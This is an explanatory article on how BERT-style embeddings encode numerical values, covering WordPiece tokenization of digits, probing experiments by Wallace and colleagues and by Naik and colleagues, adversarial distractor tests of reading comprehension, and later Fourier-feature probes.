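# How well BERT-style embeddings represent numbers, and the adversarial tests of their numerical reasoning

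## How BERT turns a written number into a vector

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. It takes in text and computes a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, for each piece of that text. Other programs use these embeddings to classify the text, find an answer in it or compare it with other texts. For some years BERT and close relatives such as RoBERTa were the default tools of language processing, and the survey *Representing Numbers in NLP* (Thawani, Pujara and colleagues, 2021) called BERT the field's "workhorse".

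BERT processes the string "72" the way it processes any word, and no part of the model receives the quantity the string stands for. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether the vectors represent that quantity anyway, and whether systems that use the vectors calculate with numbers or rely on regularities in the data. They use the word numeracy for the ability to represent the value of a written number and to compare or combine such values.

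### From digits to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into units called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who introduced the model in *BERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a cutting method called WordPiece. Common words have their own tokens, while the tokenizer assembles rarer words from several sub-word pieces. As Song and Zhou (2021) describe in *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*, the tokenizer splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks. It then goes through each word from the left, takes the longest string in the vocabulary, and repeats this with the rest of the word. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word, so "overbearing" becomes "over" and "##bearing".

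How BERT represents a number depends on which strings of digits have an entry in its vocabulary. An undated blog post, *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, gives the counts for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. All ten digits and all hundred two-digit strings have an entry, but only 258 of the thousand three-digit strings and 304 of the ten thousand four-digit strings do. Most of those four-digit strings are years from the past five centuries.

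BERT receives 72 as a single token but 799 in pieces. Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023), in *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, give those pieces as 79 and ##9, and point out that 800 shares neither of them. The token 79 contributes 790 to the value of 799, but it is the same token that represents an age of seventy-nine, and nothing in it marks the difference.

BERT's tokenizer tends to split longer numbers into more pieces. In *FiNER*, a study of company filings, Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2022) found that it split "12.78" into three pieces and "9,323.0" into five: 9, the comma, 323, the decimal point and 0. The task was to attach the right accounting label to each amount, and BERT scored 75.1 out of 100, against 77.3 for an older kind of network that read whole words. They attribute the gap to the splitting, because amounts averaged 2.53 pieces and BERT had to label every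 piece correctly. The task didn't test how well BERT represented the numbers' values, but the result does show that splitting numbers can hurt its performance.

Other models also tokenize numbers unevenly. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that GPT-3's tokenizer may have a single token for a string such as 710 but none for 711. Several later models switched to splitting numbers into single digits or regular blocks of three. ModernBERT, a newer model of BERT's type, has tokens for 877 of the three-digit strings and 197 of the four-digit ones, according to *ModernBERT's context-free embeddings*, on the blog Rami's Ramblings.

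### From tokens to vectors

During training, BERT learns a vector for each token in its vocabulary, which is 768 numbers long in the standard version, BERT-base. The model looks up this vector whenever the token occurs. The embedding is static, so the 11 in "I woke up at 11" has the same vector as the 11 in "I earn $11 per month", a pair of sentences from Thawani and colleagues. BERT then adds one vector for the token's position and another for which of two text segments it belongs to.

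The sum then passes through twelve layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from all the vectors in the sequence, so the two 11s already differ after the first layer. The result is a contextual embedding. BERT is an encoder, so its layers use the text on both sides of a token. In a decoder, such as GPT or Llama, each token's vector is computed only from that token and those before it, and the model produces text by predicting the next token.

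When BERT splits a number into several pieces, the number has no single vector. The number 799 enters as two vectors and leaves as two, so anyone who wants one embedding for it has to average them, choose one, or train something to combine them. The embedding lookup alone could in principle supply the value of 72, which is a single piece. It cannot supply the value of 799, because the layers would have to work out that one more digit follows the 79 and that the 79 therefore stands for 790, which they may do.

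### What the training rewards

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. The main exercise was filling gaps. A program picked 15% of the tokens at random. In most of these places (80%) it put a mask marker, in 10% a random token, and in the remaining 10% it left the original standing. For each picked place BERT then had to output a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. (A second exercise was to predict whether one sentence had followed another in the source.) The score for the gaps was cross-entropy:

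loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the correct token)

If the hidden token is 72 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, whether the other 0.9 goes to 71, 5 or "banana". Papers on much later models criticize this loss for the same reason. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025), on models that score images, notes that when the target is 2, the answers 1 and 9 get the same loss. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) proposes an extra training term that takes numerical distance into account.

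If the tokens 72 and 5 were swapped everywhere in the training text, training would run exactly as before, apart from the random starting values, and the two vectors would end up in each other's places. The training objective does not require the vectors for 71 and 72 to be close, so any closeness between them comes from the training text.

### Why text might teach the order anyway

We can reasonably expect numbers of similar size to have similar vectors, because they appear in similar contexts. Thawani and colleagues remark that a sentence about waking up at 11 would work equally well with 10, and the same holds for 71 and 72 as ages, temperatures or speeds. A model that has to give two tokens similar probabilities in many of the same masked positions will tend to learn similar vectors for them.

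Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this intuition into mathematics for calendar months and historical years. Their assumption is that how often two such words occur together depends, apart from how common each one is, only on the gap between them:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

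This assumption holds well in Wikipedia, where C falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. From it, the paper proves that static embeddings trained on co-occurrence alone must place the months on a closed loop and the years on a smooth open curve, and that a simple linear formula can recover the year from the vector. The months still formed a circle in the right order when all co-occurrences of one month with another were removed, because words such as "ski" appear far more often with December than with August.

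The proofs cover static embeddings and not BERT's layers, though the predictions also matched the large language models tested. Years are a favourable case because texts about history often mention neighbouring years together. It is much less clear whether numbers like 4,731 and 4,732 benefit in the same way. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* reports that the year tokens in BERT's own static vectors form a line in two kinds of low-dimensional projection that favour local neighbourhoods. The line is more scattered in a plain linear projection.

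Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested how the training text affects number vectors. They trained transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, on ten billion tokens of web text and on altered copies of it. They then examined the vectors of the numbers 0 to 999 for information about remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10, not about size. A linear classifier could read the remainder from the vectors learned from the original text. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random from the overall frequencies, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the models had learned remainders from the context in which each number appears. However, a regular wave with periods of 2, 5 and 10 was visible across the vectors in every version, including the one where no remainder was readable. Such a pattern is therefore weak evidence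 that the vectors hold usable information about numbers.

### Probes

Researchers usually test what an embedding encodes with a probe, a small model trained to predict one property from frozen embeddings. Later studies of numbers followed the method Wallace, Wang and colleagues used in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019). They trained a probe to predict each integer's value from its vector, using a random 80% of the integers in a range such as 0 to 99, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They scored it by root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of a miss in the units of the number. For comparison, a probe that answers 49.5 for every integer from 0 to 99 has an RMSE of about 29.

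A flexible probe can memorise that one vector goes with 17 and another with 64 even if the vectors are random noise, which is why it is tested on numbers held out of its training. Memorisation doesn't help with those numbers, so if the probe succeeds on them, the vectors must contain information about value. BERT's vectors pass this test for small numbers but are much less exact for large ones.

A successful probe doesn't show that BERT, or a system that uses BERT, makes any use of the information, because the probe is added from outside. The probe may also do some of the computation itself. Wallace and colleagues tried both a linear probe and a three-layer network. If a linear probe can recover the number's value, the vector encodes it fairly directly, whereas a three-layer network may have extracted it from a much more complicated encoding. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the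 value is missing either, since the vector may encode it in some other form.

Testing on unseen numbers inside the training range is interpolation, and testing on numbers outside it is extrapolation. Wallace and colleagues tested extrapolation by training on integers from −500 to 500 and testing on integers as far out as −2,000 and 2,000. Going outside the training range often changes both the size of the number and how BERT's tokenizer splits it, so a failure beyond 999 doesn't by itself show which change caused it.

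### Changing the question

Researchers use probes to examine vectors, and they alter test questions to find out what a whole system does with numbers. A perturbation is a controlled edit of a test question, and an adversarial test is a set of perturbations chosen to expose a suspected weakness.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ran the first general test of this sort for reading comprehension, a year before BERT. The systems answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by selecting a span of the text. Jia and Liang appended a distractor sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880 (Prague), they added that Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. Across sixteen systems, the average F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the word overlap between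 predicted and correct answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, though much of that drop came from counting the worst result over as many as five versions of an item. With a single random distractor, people scored 89.2.

Two requirements from Jia and Liang's paper apply to every later test. The edited item must be valid, meaning that a person would accept the recorded answer as correct, and it must stay close to the original. Jia and Liang also distinguish two kinds of failure. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning has stayed the same, and an overstable model keeps its answer when the meaning has changed. Most suspected failures of number reasoning are cases of overstability.

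Different edits to a passage should affect the answer differently. Wallace and colleagues give a passage that dates Super Bowl XXXI to 1997 and Super Bowl XXXVII to 2003, and ask how many years lie between them. Adding a sentence about a stadium that opened in 1988 should leave the answer at 6, while changing 2003 to 2009 should make it 12. Deleting the sentence with the dates leaves the question without an answer, so a system that still outputs 6 was getting it from somewhere other than the passage. The same edit can also affect different questions differently. Adding 10 to every distance in a football report doesn't change the answer to "who kicked the longest field goal?" but does change the answer to "how long was it?".

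### What would count as arithmetic

Nobody can settle by inspection whether a network "really" calculates, so it is more useful to define arithmetic by behaviour. A system does arithmetic over some range of numbers if its answers change as the operation dictates when a number changes, stay the same when the wording changes or irrelevant information is added, and stop being right when a necessary number is missing. It should also handle rare numbers about as well as common ones. A system is pattern matching if it answers from regularities in the training or test data in a way that fails when the numbers, their form or the wording change. *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022) names two possible regularities, the order in which numbers appear and the frequency of words. It hypothesizes that systems rely on them especially when a preprocessing step has replaced each number with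 a placeholder, which removes the number's value.

The question-answering model that Wallace and colleagues studied assigns each number in a passage a coefficient of +1, −1 or 0, and its answer is the resulting sum. For the Super Bowl question, it needs only +1 on one year and −1 on the other, and the neighbouring words are enough to determine these. If a changed year moved the correct answer from 6 to 12, the model would still get it right. But a fixed formula does the subtraction, so the network may not represent which year is later.

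The range of the numbers tested matters just as much. A table of all ten thousand sums of two numbers below 100 would give the right answer after any edit that keeps the numbers below 100, and would fail only on larger ones. People who add in columns also make more mistakes as numbers get longer, so a gradual decline with length is compatible with arithmetic. A collapse right at the edge of the training range is more suggestive of memorization. *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models* (2020) splits numbers into single digits to make their values easier to compute. Column addition works digit by digit, without using the fact that 799 is close to 800, so a model could represent magnitudes well and add badly, or add well even though a probe recovers hardly any magnitude from its vectors.

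## Reading a number's value from its embedding: the experiments of 2019

In 2019 two research groups tested whether embeddings trained on ordinary text represent the values of numbers, and they reached seemingly opposite verdicts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that standard embeddings capture numeracy to a surprising degree, with BERT less exact than the others. In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues judged the popular word embeddings of the time inadequate for numbers. The two groups tested several of the same kinds of embeddings, so most of the disagreement comes from differences between their tests.

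### Three tasks for a probe

Wallace and colleagues found that a question-answering model compared numbers better than they had expected, although it had no component for magnitude. They reasoned that the information about magnitude must come from the model's embeddings, and designed three artificial tasks to test this.

In the decoding task, the probe receives the vector of one number and outputs its value, so the vector for "71" should yield 71.0. In the list-maximum task, it receives the vectors of five numbers and picks the position of the largest, which a guess gets right one time in five. In the addition task, it receives two vectors side by side and outputs the sum. It is trained only on the error in the sum, so it must extract the two values without ever being given them. The probe was a three-layer network for decoding and addition, and an LSTM for list maximum. An LSTM is a network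 that reads the five vectors in order and keeps a running memory.

They built the test lists and sums only from the 20% of integers outside the training pool. If a probe had to add 4,731 and 208, neither number had appeared in its training data. They did this for five random splits, the same five for every embedding, and averaged the results.

The embeddings differ in how they treat a string of digits. GloVe and word2vec, static embeddings that predate BERT, give each whole numeral its own vector of 300 numbers. ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, builds a word's vector from its characters using a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the string and keeps each filter's strongest response. The BERT model was the lower-case version of BERT-base, which takes sub-word pieces as input.

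The points of comparison were a random vector for each number, an untrained character network with random weights, an embedding consisting of the number's value on a logarithmic scale, and a character network trained on the task together with the probe. Each cell below gives the scores for 0–99, 0–999 and 0–9,999, in that order.

| Embedding | Decoding (RMSE) | List maximum (accuracy) | Addition (RMSE) |
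| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | 29.86 / 292.88 / 2,882.62 | 0.16 / 0.23 / 0.21 | 42.03 / 410.33 / 4,389.39 |
| Untrained character network | 2.64 / 9.67 / 44.40 | 0.97 / 0.87 / 0.84 | 1.41 / 14.43 / 69.14 |
| The value itself (log scale) | 1.20 / 11.23 / 275.50 | 0.99 / 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 15.98 / 654.33 |
| GloVe | 2.23 / 13.77 / 174.21 | 0.90 / 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 16.51 / 180.31 |
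| ELMo | 2.35 / 13.48 / 62.20 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 15.50 / 45.71 |
| BERT | 3.21 / 29.00 / 431.78 | 0.95 / 0.62 / 0.52 | 4.56 / 67.81 / 454.78 |
| Character network trained on the task | 2.50 / 4.92 / 11.57 | 0.97 / 0.93 / 0.88 | 1.19 / 7.75 / 15.09 |

### What an error of 432 means

An RMSE means little without the range. A probe that has learned nothing does best to answer with the middle of the range every time. For N consecutive integers its error is then

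RMSE = √((N² − 1) / 12)

which is about 2,887 for 0–9,999. Random vectors scored 2,883, so with them the probe did no better than this. BERT's 432 is 15% of the know-nothing error.

If the probe's errors follow a bell curve, its estimate of 4,731 from BERT's vector falls between about 4,300 and 5,160 two times out of three. That is accurate enough to tell 4,731 from 9,000 but not from 5,000. In the 0–99 range, the probe's estimate of 72 would usually fall between 69 and 75. BERT's vectors therefore hold a number's rough size, but for large numbers the probe could not recover anything like the exact value.

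BERT's RMSE rose from 3.21 to 431.78 as the range grew a hundredfold. As a share of the know-nothing error, it went from 11% to 10% to 15%. GloVe, ELMo and the character networks improved by this measure, while the embedding that is just the number's own value got worse, from 4% to 10%. The probe had 80 numbers to learn from in the smallest range and 8,000 in the largest. Its error with ELMo's vectors fell from 8% to 2% of the know-nothing error, but its error with BERT's vectors did not improve with the extra examples.

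The results for addition were similar. In the largest range, BERT's RMSE was 455, while always answering with the mean sum would give about 4,082. BERT also did better than decoding the two numbers separately and adding the answers, since two independent errors of 432 would combine to about 611. The addition probe had far more training examples, because the researchers formed pairs from the training pool.

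### The lists became tighter

The fall in BERT's list-maximum accuracy, from 0.95 to 0.62 to 0.52, also needs a correction, because the lists changed with the range. Wallace and colleagues first drew the five numbers at random from the whole pool, but such numbers usually lie far apart and are easy to rank. To keep the numbers closer together, they instead drew one base integer from the pool, added random amounts from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01 times the size of the range, and rounded each result to the nearest number in the pool.

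The variance grows in proportion to the range, so the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, and the largest exceeds the runner-up by 0.67. Before rounding, that gives these distances:

| Range | Standard deviation | Smallest to largest | Largest to runner-up | Smallest to largest, as share of range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
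| 0–99 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.3% |
| 0–999 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 0.74% |
| 0–9,999 | 10 | 23 | 6.7 | 0.23% |

A typical list from the largest range might be 4,719, 4,726, 4,731, 4,738 and 4,744. Relative to the size of the range, these numbers are ten times closer together than those in a list from 0–99.

Rounding widens this difference. The test pool holds only one integer in five, so its members lie about five apart on average. With a standard deviation of 1, most draws in the 0–99 range would round back to the base number, and by a rough calculation nearly half of the test lists would consist of one number repeated five times. That can't have happened. If the first copy had counted as the maximum, a probe on random vectors could have scored far above chance by always choosing the first position, but it scored 0.16. If the label had been arbitrary, BERT could not have reached 0.95. The researchers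 presumably excluded repeats, although the paper doesn't say so. The five numbers in a list from 0–99 would then span about a fifth of the range.

Every embedding lost accuracy as the range grew, and even the one that consists of the number's own value fell from 0.99 to 0.68. GloVe lost 18 points, ELMo 22 and BERT 43, so the tighter lists explain part of BERT's drop, but a good part is due to BERT itself.

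BERT's score of 0.52 is also surprisingly high. If the probe could estimate each value only to within 432, with unrelated errors, it would find the largest of five numbers that span 23 about as often as by guessing. The list-maximum probe must therefore have used finer information than the decoding probe recovered. One possible explanation is that neighbouring numbers often share their first piece. If BERT splits 4,719 and 4,731 into 47 and a remainder, the probe only has to compare the remainders, without locating either number between 0 and 9,999. This would not work when BERT splits two neighbours at different places.

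### Characters against sub-word pieces

Wallace and colleagues suspected that BERT's weakness came from splitting numbers into sub-word pieces, since two numbers of similar value can be split very differently. The scores mostly fit this explanation. Below 100, where each number is a single token, BERT came close to GloVe and ELMo on list maximum and decoding. It fell clearly behind on those tasks in the 0–999 range, where splitting begins. Splitting cannot explain BERT's addition error, which was already about five times that of GloVe and ELMo below 100. GloVe clearly beat BERT on large numbers without reading characters, which suggests that having one unit per number already helps.

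The comparison isn't controlled, though, because ELMo and BERT differ in architecture and training as well as in how they read digits, and the experiment didn't include a BERT trained on single digits. Even so, the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists inconsistent splitting of numbers among the main structural causes of poor numeracy.

The character networks gave cleaner evidence that digit alignment matters. Software usually pads short strings to equal length with blanks on the right, so the tens digit of 11 lines up with the hundreds digit of 110. When the researchers put the blanks on the left, so that units lined up with units, the networks learned faster and made substantially smaller errors on new numbers. (*Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (2020) attributes this result to ELMo, but the appendix describes character networks that the researchers trained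 on the tasks themselves.) BERT's tokenizer also works from the left, so it aligns numbers at their first digit, much as right-padding does.

The result that fits the paper's headline claim least well came from the untrained character network. Its weights were random, yet on numbers from 0 to 9,999 the probe decoded its vectors with an error of 44, against 62 for ELMo and 432 for BERT. Such a network still gives related vectors to strings that share digits, and the probe can learn to convert the digits into a value. A good score for a model that reads characters or word pieces may therefore mean only that the digits can be recovered from its vector. Random vectors are a weak control for this because they keep no information about the digits.

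Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that probes can often extract a good deal of information from random features, and that researchers should compare scores on trained features with that baseline. Wallace and colleagues did not test a BERT with random weights, so their experiment can't separate what BERT learned about numbers from what its input already contained.

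GloVe and word2vec give better evidence that models can learn magnitude from text, because they represent 72 and 73 as unrelated symbols, without their digits. If a probe can roughly estimate the value of a numeral it wasn't trained on, the information can only have come from the texts in which the numeral occurred. GloVe's error was 14 on 0–999 and 174 on 0–9,999, which are 5% and 6% of the error from guessing without the embedding. The same argument applies to BERT's numbers below 100, which are single tokens.

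### Decimals, negatives and number words

Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways of writing numbers. For decimals they ran only the list-maximum task, and in half of the lists the five numbers differed only after the point, as in 15.3, 15.6, 15.1, 15.8 and 15.2. BERT scored 0.82 on numbers up to 99.9 and 0.51 on numbers up to 999.9. The researchers say that BERT in particular struggles with decimals, and they think its sub-word pieces are the likely cause. Their scores support this only weakly. ELMo, which reads characters, fell about as much, from 0.91 to 0.59, and in the smaller range BERT did as well as a character-level LSTM trained on the task, which scored 0.81.

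Negative numbers caused little trouble. On lists drawn from −50 to 50, BERT scored 0.94 and ELMo 0.96. (The paper's text excludes GloVe and word2vec from this test because negative numerals are not in their vocabularies, yet its table gives both a score of 0.89.)

BERT did much worse with number words. When the researchers wrote the numbers from 0 to 99 as words such as "seventy-five", BERT's list-maximum accuracy was 0.66 and its decoding error was 13.55, nearly half the error of 29 expected with no information about the number. Word2vec scored 0.91 and 3.94. BERT's tokenizer splits at punctuation, so "seventy-five" becomes three tokens, including the hyphen, while word2vec has one vector for the whole word. The same contrast appears with long numerals, but here it affects values that BERT handles well when they are written as digits.

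### Outside the training range

All of these scores come from interpolation. To test extrapolation, Wallace and colleagues trained probes to find the maximum of a list using numbers from 0 to 150, then tested them on lists of slightly larger numbers.

| Embedding | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Untrained character network | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
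| BERT | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ELMo | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Character network trained on the task | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

BERT and GloVe did no better than guessing on the two wider ranges. The length of the numbers can't be the reason, because the training range included the three-digit numbers from 100 to 150. The trained character network held up best. It may have learned to compare numbers digit by digit, which works on 187 as it does on 137.

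Probes trained on numbers from −500 to 500 decoded poorly when tested on numbers out to ±2,000. With BERT's vectors, the answers for large numbers mostly stayed near the top of the training range, so a number such as 1,900 came out at around 500. With word2vec, the answers fell almost steadily as the true number rose.

The probe's failure to extrapolate doesn't prove that BERT's vector for 1,900 lacks the value. Training fits a neural network to its examples but doesn't constrain its output elsewhere, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes poor extrapolation to neural networks themselves. In practice, though, any system that puts a trained layer on top of BERT's vectors has the same limitation as the probe and needs training examples from the range in which it will work.

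### The nearest-neighbour tests

In their main tests, Naik and colleagues used the vectors as they were, without training a probe, and checked whether numbers close in value have vectors close in direction, measured by cosine similarity. Each test checks whether a number's vector is closer to that of its nearest neighbour on the number line than to that of some other number. The tests have three grades of difficulty. In the broad test, the other number is the most distant one available, so 3 must be closer to 4 than to 1,000,000. In the strict test, it is the second-nearest number, so 3 must be closer to 4 than to 5. In the one-against-all test, 3 must be closer to 4 than to any other number in the set.

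They tested static embeddings only, and not BERT. These are scores on 2,260 numerals, as percentages of tests passed:

| Embedding | One against all | Strict | Broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | 0.04 | 49.82 | 49.34 |
| GloVe (6 billion tokens, 300 numbers per vector) | 18.41 | 62.92 | 83.98 |
| FastText (Wikipedia) | 13.94 | 59.96 | 96.15 |
| Skip-gram (the word2vec method) | 8.85 | 55.40 | 96.42 |

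The vectors separate very small numbers from very large ones but do little better than chance at telling 4 from 5. Naik and colleagues traced the success on distant numbers to context. Words such as "census" and "election" often follow large numbers in Wikipedia, while the names of months and the percent sign follow the numbers from 1 to 10. They also trained embeddings on 56 million sentences that all contained numbers, and these did no better than embeddings trained on 56 million sentences chosen without that condition.

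They also tested whether "3" and "three" have similar vectors, and most embeddings did no better than random ones. Wallace and colleagues did not test this. They trained and tested their number-word probes only on words, so a probe could score well even if the vectors for "three" and "3" were far apart.

### How the two methods come apart

Cosine similarity uses every coordinate of a vector, while a probe learns to use only those that bear on the number's value. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, the first a hundredth of the value and the second 1 for even numbers or −1 for odd ones. Then 10 would be (0.10, 1), 11 would be (0.11, −1) and 12 would be (0.12, 1). By cosine, 10 is almost identical to 12 and nearly opposite to 11, so it fails the strict test. A linear probe can multiply the first coordinate by 100 and recover all three numbers exactly. Actual number embeddings have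 hundreds of coordinates, and many of them reflect whether a number is typically a year, an age, a price or a round figure.

The two groups also required different levels of precision. In the 0–999 range, GloVe's decoding error was 14, which is good compared with the error of 289 expected with no information about the number. The strict test requires a difference of one to be detectable. A vector that holds a number's value to within 14 should pass the broad test and score close to chance on the strict one, which is roughly what GloVe did. Naik and colleagues also found that magnitude was recoverable. When they predicted a number's value from the values of its nearest neighbours in the vector space, the widely used embeddings explained between 41% and 83% of the variance. Thawani and colleagues later classed decoding and the comparison of sizes as approximate numeracy, and addition as exact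 numeracy.

Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Numeral Embedding*, applied both one-against-all tests and probes to the same vectors. Ordinary skip-gram vectors passed only 12% of the one-against-all tests on 2,342 frequent numerals, but a probe with two hidden layers predicted the difference between two numerals from these vectors with an RMSE of 4.66. That figure makes the probe look more accurate than it is, because the researchers split pairs of numerals, rather than individual numerals, into training and test sets, so nearly every test numeral had also appeared in training. On decoding, where the test numerals were new, the error was 1,035. When they used the difference probe to pick the closest numerals, it passed 2% of the one-against-all tests, because an error of 4.66 is small on a scale of thousands but far too large to identify the nearest neighbour.

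Another embedding in the same study had the opposite results. It consisted of a number's value on a logarithmic scale, with ones in all the remaining coordinates. It passed 84% of the one-against-all nearest-neighbour tests, the best result of any method, but failed the probing tests completely, with a difference error of 3,792. This was probably because the single informative coordinate varied too little for the probe to learn to use it.

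A probe and a nearest-neighbour test can both give good results when neighbouring numbers have neighbouring vectors. In *Methods for Numeracy-Preserving Word Embeddings*, Sundararaman, Si and colleagues (2020) constructed vectors so that the angle between any two grows in proportion to the distance between their numbers. These vectors passed 96% of the one-against-all tests and had a decoding error of 3.16 on 0–9,999. But a probe can also succeed when the neighbours are wrong, and vectors learned from text are the usual example.

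Newer models have the same problem. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) observes that similarity between embeddings does not reliably follow numerical closeness, and raises the question of how often a model would have to see 153 to learn how it differs from 154. Studies have also produced conflicting results about the scale on which models arrange numbers. One study reduced the vectors to a few dimensions and found a logarithmic scale, while linear probes in another pointed to a linear scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares the two and argues that a single smooth logarithmic encoding would produce both results.

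### How much the probe contributes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a grammatical task a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo's vectors to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and then on a nonsense version in which every word had a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the nonsense version. A linear probe did about as well on the real task (97.2%) but much worse on the nonsense version (71.2%), so its score on the real task is better evidence about the vectors.

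Memorisation of this kind could explain the small difference error that Jiang and colleagues reported, but not the results of Wallace and colleagues, who tested on held-out numbers. However, a three-layer network that can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels can also compute a value from digits, as the untrained character network shows. The linear probe is therefore the more telling test, and BERT did worse on it. On 0–999, BERT's decoding error was 64 with the linear probe and 29 with the three-layer probe, while ELMo's linear error was 22 and GloVe's 23. For numbers below 50 or so, which the vectors order in a fairly simple way, a linear probe on BERT had an error of about 3. For three-digit numbers, a good part of BERT's apparent numeracy depends on computation done by the probe.

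Some of the decoding error can come from the probe itself. An embedding that was simply the number's value should have been trivial to decode, but the probe's error on 0–9,999 was still 275, worse than with GloVe. Wallace and colleagues tried tiny networks, other activation functions and rescaled inputs, but none solved the problem. Some of BERT's error of 432 may therefore come from a poorly trained probe. On their code page, they say that results vary a good deal between runs and recommend adjusting the probe's settings for each embedding. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) studied later language models with a probe suited to the wave-like structure of their number vectors, and concluded that earlier work had strongly underestimated the vectors' accuracy.

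### Numbers without a sentence

Wallace and colleagues gave BERT each numeral alone. BERT was trained on running text, where a numeral like "4731" hardly ever appears by itself, and the researchers warn in a footnote that language models may behave strangely on such input. For ELMo, they also tested the vector from before the context layers and found little difference in the results, but they report no such check for BERT.

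Work on ordinary words suggests that embedding numbers without a surrounding sentence may have put BERT at a disadvantage. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) notes that vectors from a contextual model that reads one word at a time perform very poorly on standard tests of word meaning. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, obtained significantly better vectors by averaging a word's embeddings over many sentences. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that even a simple prompt around the word improves the word vectors of models built to embed whole texts. None of these studies was about numbers, and context may help numerals less than words, because a sentence containing 4,731 seldom reveals how large that number is.

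Putting a number in a sentence can also make its value harder to read. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from the internal vectors of Mistral-7B, a decoder model. On artificial prompts, the probes explained more than 99.8% of the variance. The paper attributes this result to overfitting to very specific prompt formats, and notes that numbers in real scientific articles play many more roles than those in the prompts. BERT's vector for 4,731 in a sentence would likewise reflect whether it is a price, a population or a page number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) argues for testing numbers in context anyway, because real applications rarely handle them in isolation.

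## Later probes that recover number values almost exactly

The 2019 probes of Wallace and colleagues could recover a number below 10,000 from its BERT vector only to within about 432. Those probes output a single quantity that should rise with the number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered the exact value of nearly every integer from 0 to 999 from the embeddings of several newer decoder models, such as Llama 3. They did so using a probe that assumes an embedding describes a number by its position in several repeating cycles.

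### Waves of several periods

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, an early decoder model. The researchers used a Fourier transform to break down the way the embedding's coordinates change from one number to the next into waves of different lengths. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, whereas a coordinate that encoded size directly would rise steadily. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit. The embeddings of other pretrained models had similar patterns. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on addition alone, these waves did not appear, so the pretrained model must have acquired them from ordinary text.

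A position in a cycle takes two coordinates, like the tip of a clock hand. For a number n and a cycle of length T they are

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

*FoNE* (2025) proposes number embeddings made by hand in this way, with two coordinates for each digit. The example on the *FoNE* project page is the number 18, which gets one pair for its place in a cycle of 10 and another for its place in a cycle of 100. Here are the pairs for 18 and two other numbers:

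| Number | Cycle of 10 | Cycle of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.48, 0.88) |
| 18 | (0.31, −0.95) | (0.43, 0.90) |
| 28 | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.19, 0.98) |

The cycle of 10 gives 18 and 28 the same value, and the cycle of 100 gives 17 and 18 nearly the same value, but the two cycles together distinguish every number from 0 to 99.

These circular representations also tolerate noise. Suppose the number is 18 and each reading can be off by up to 0.2 along a circle. Neighbouring numbers are 0.06 apart on the circle of 100, so that reading narrows the number to between 15 and 21. They are 0.63 apart on the circle of 10, so the last digit must be 8, which leaves only 18. With the same error, a single coordinate that rose evenly from −1 at 0 to 1 at 99 would leave every number from 9 to 27 possible. Adding a circle of 1,000 determines the hundreds digit in the same way.

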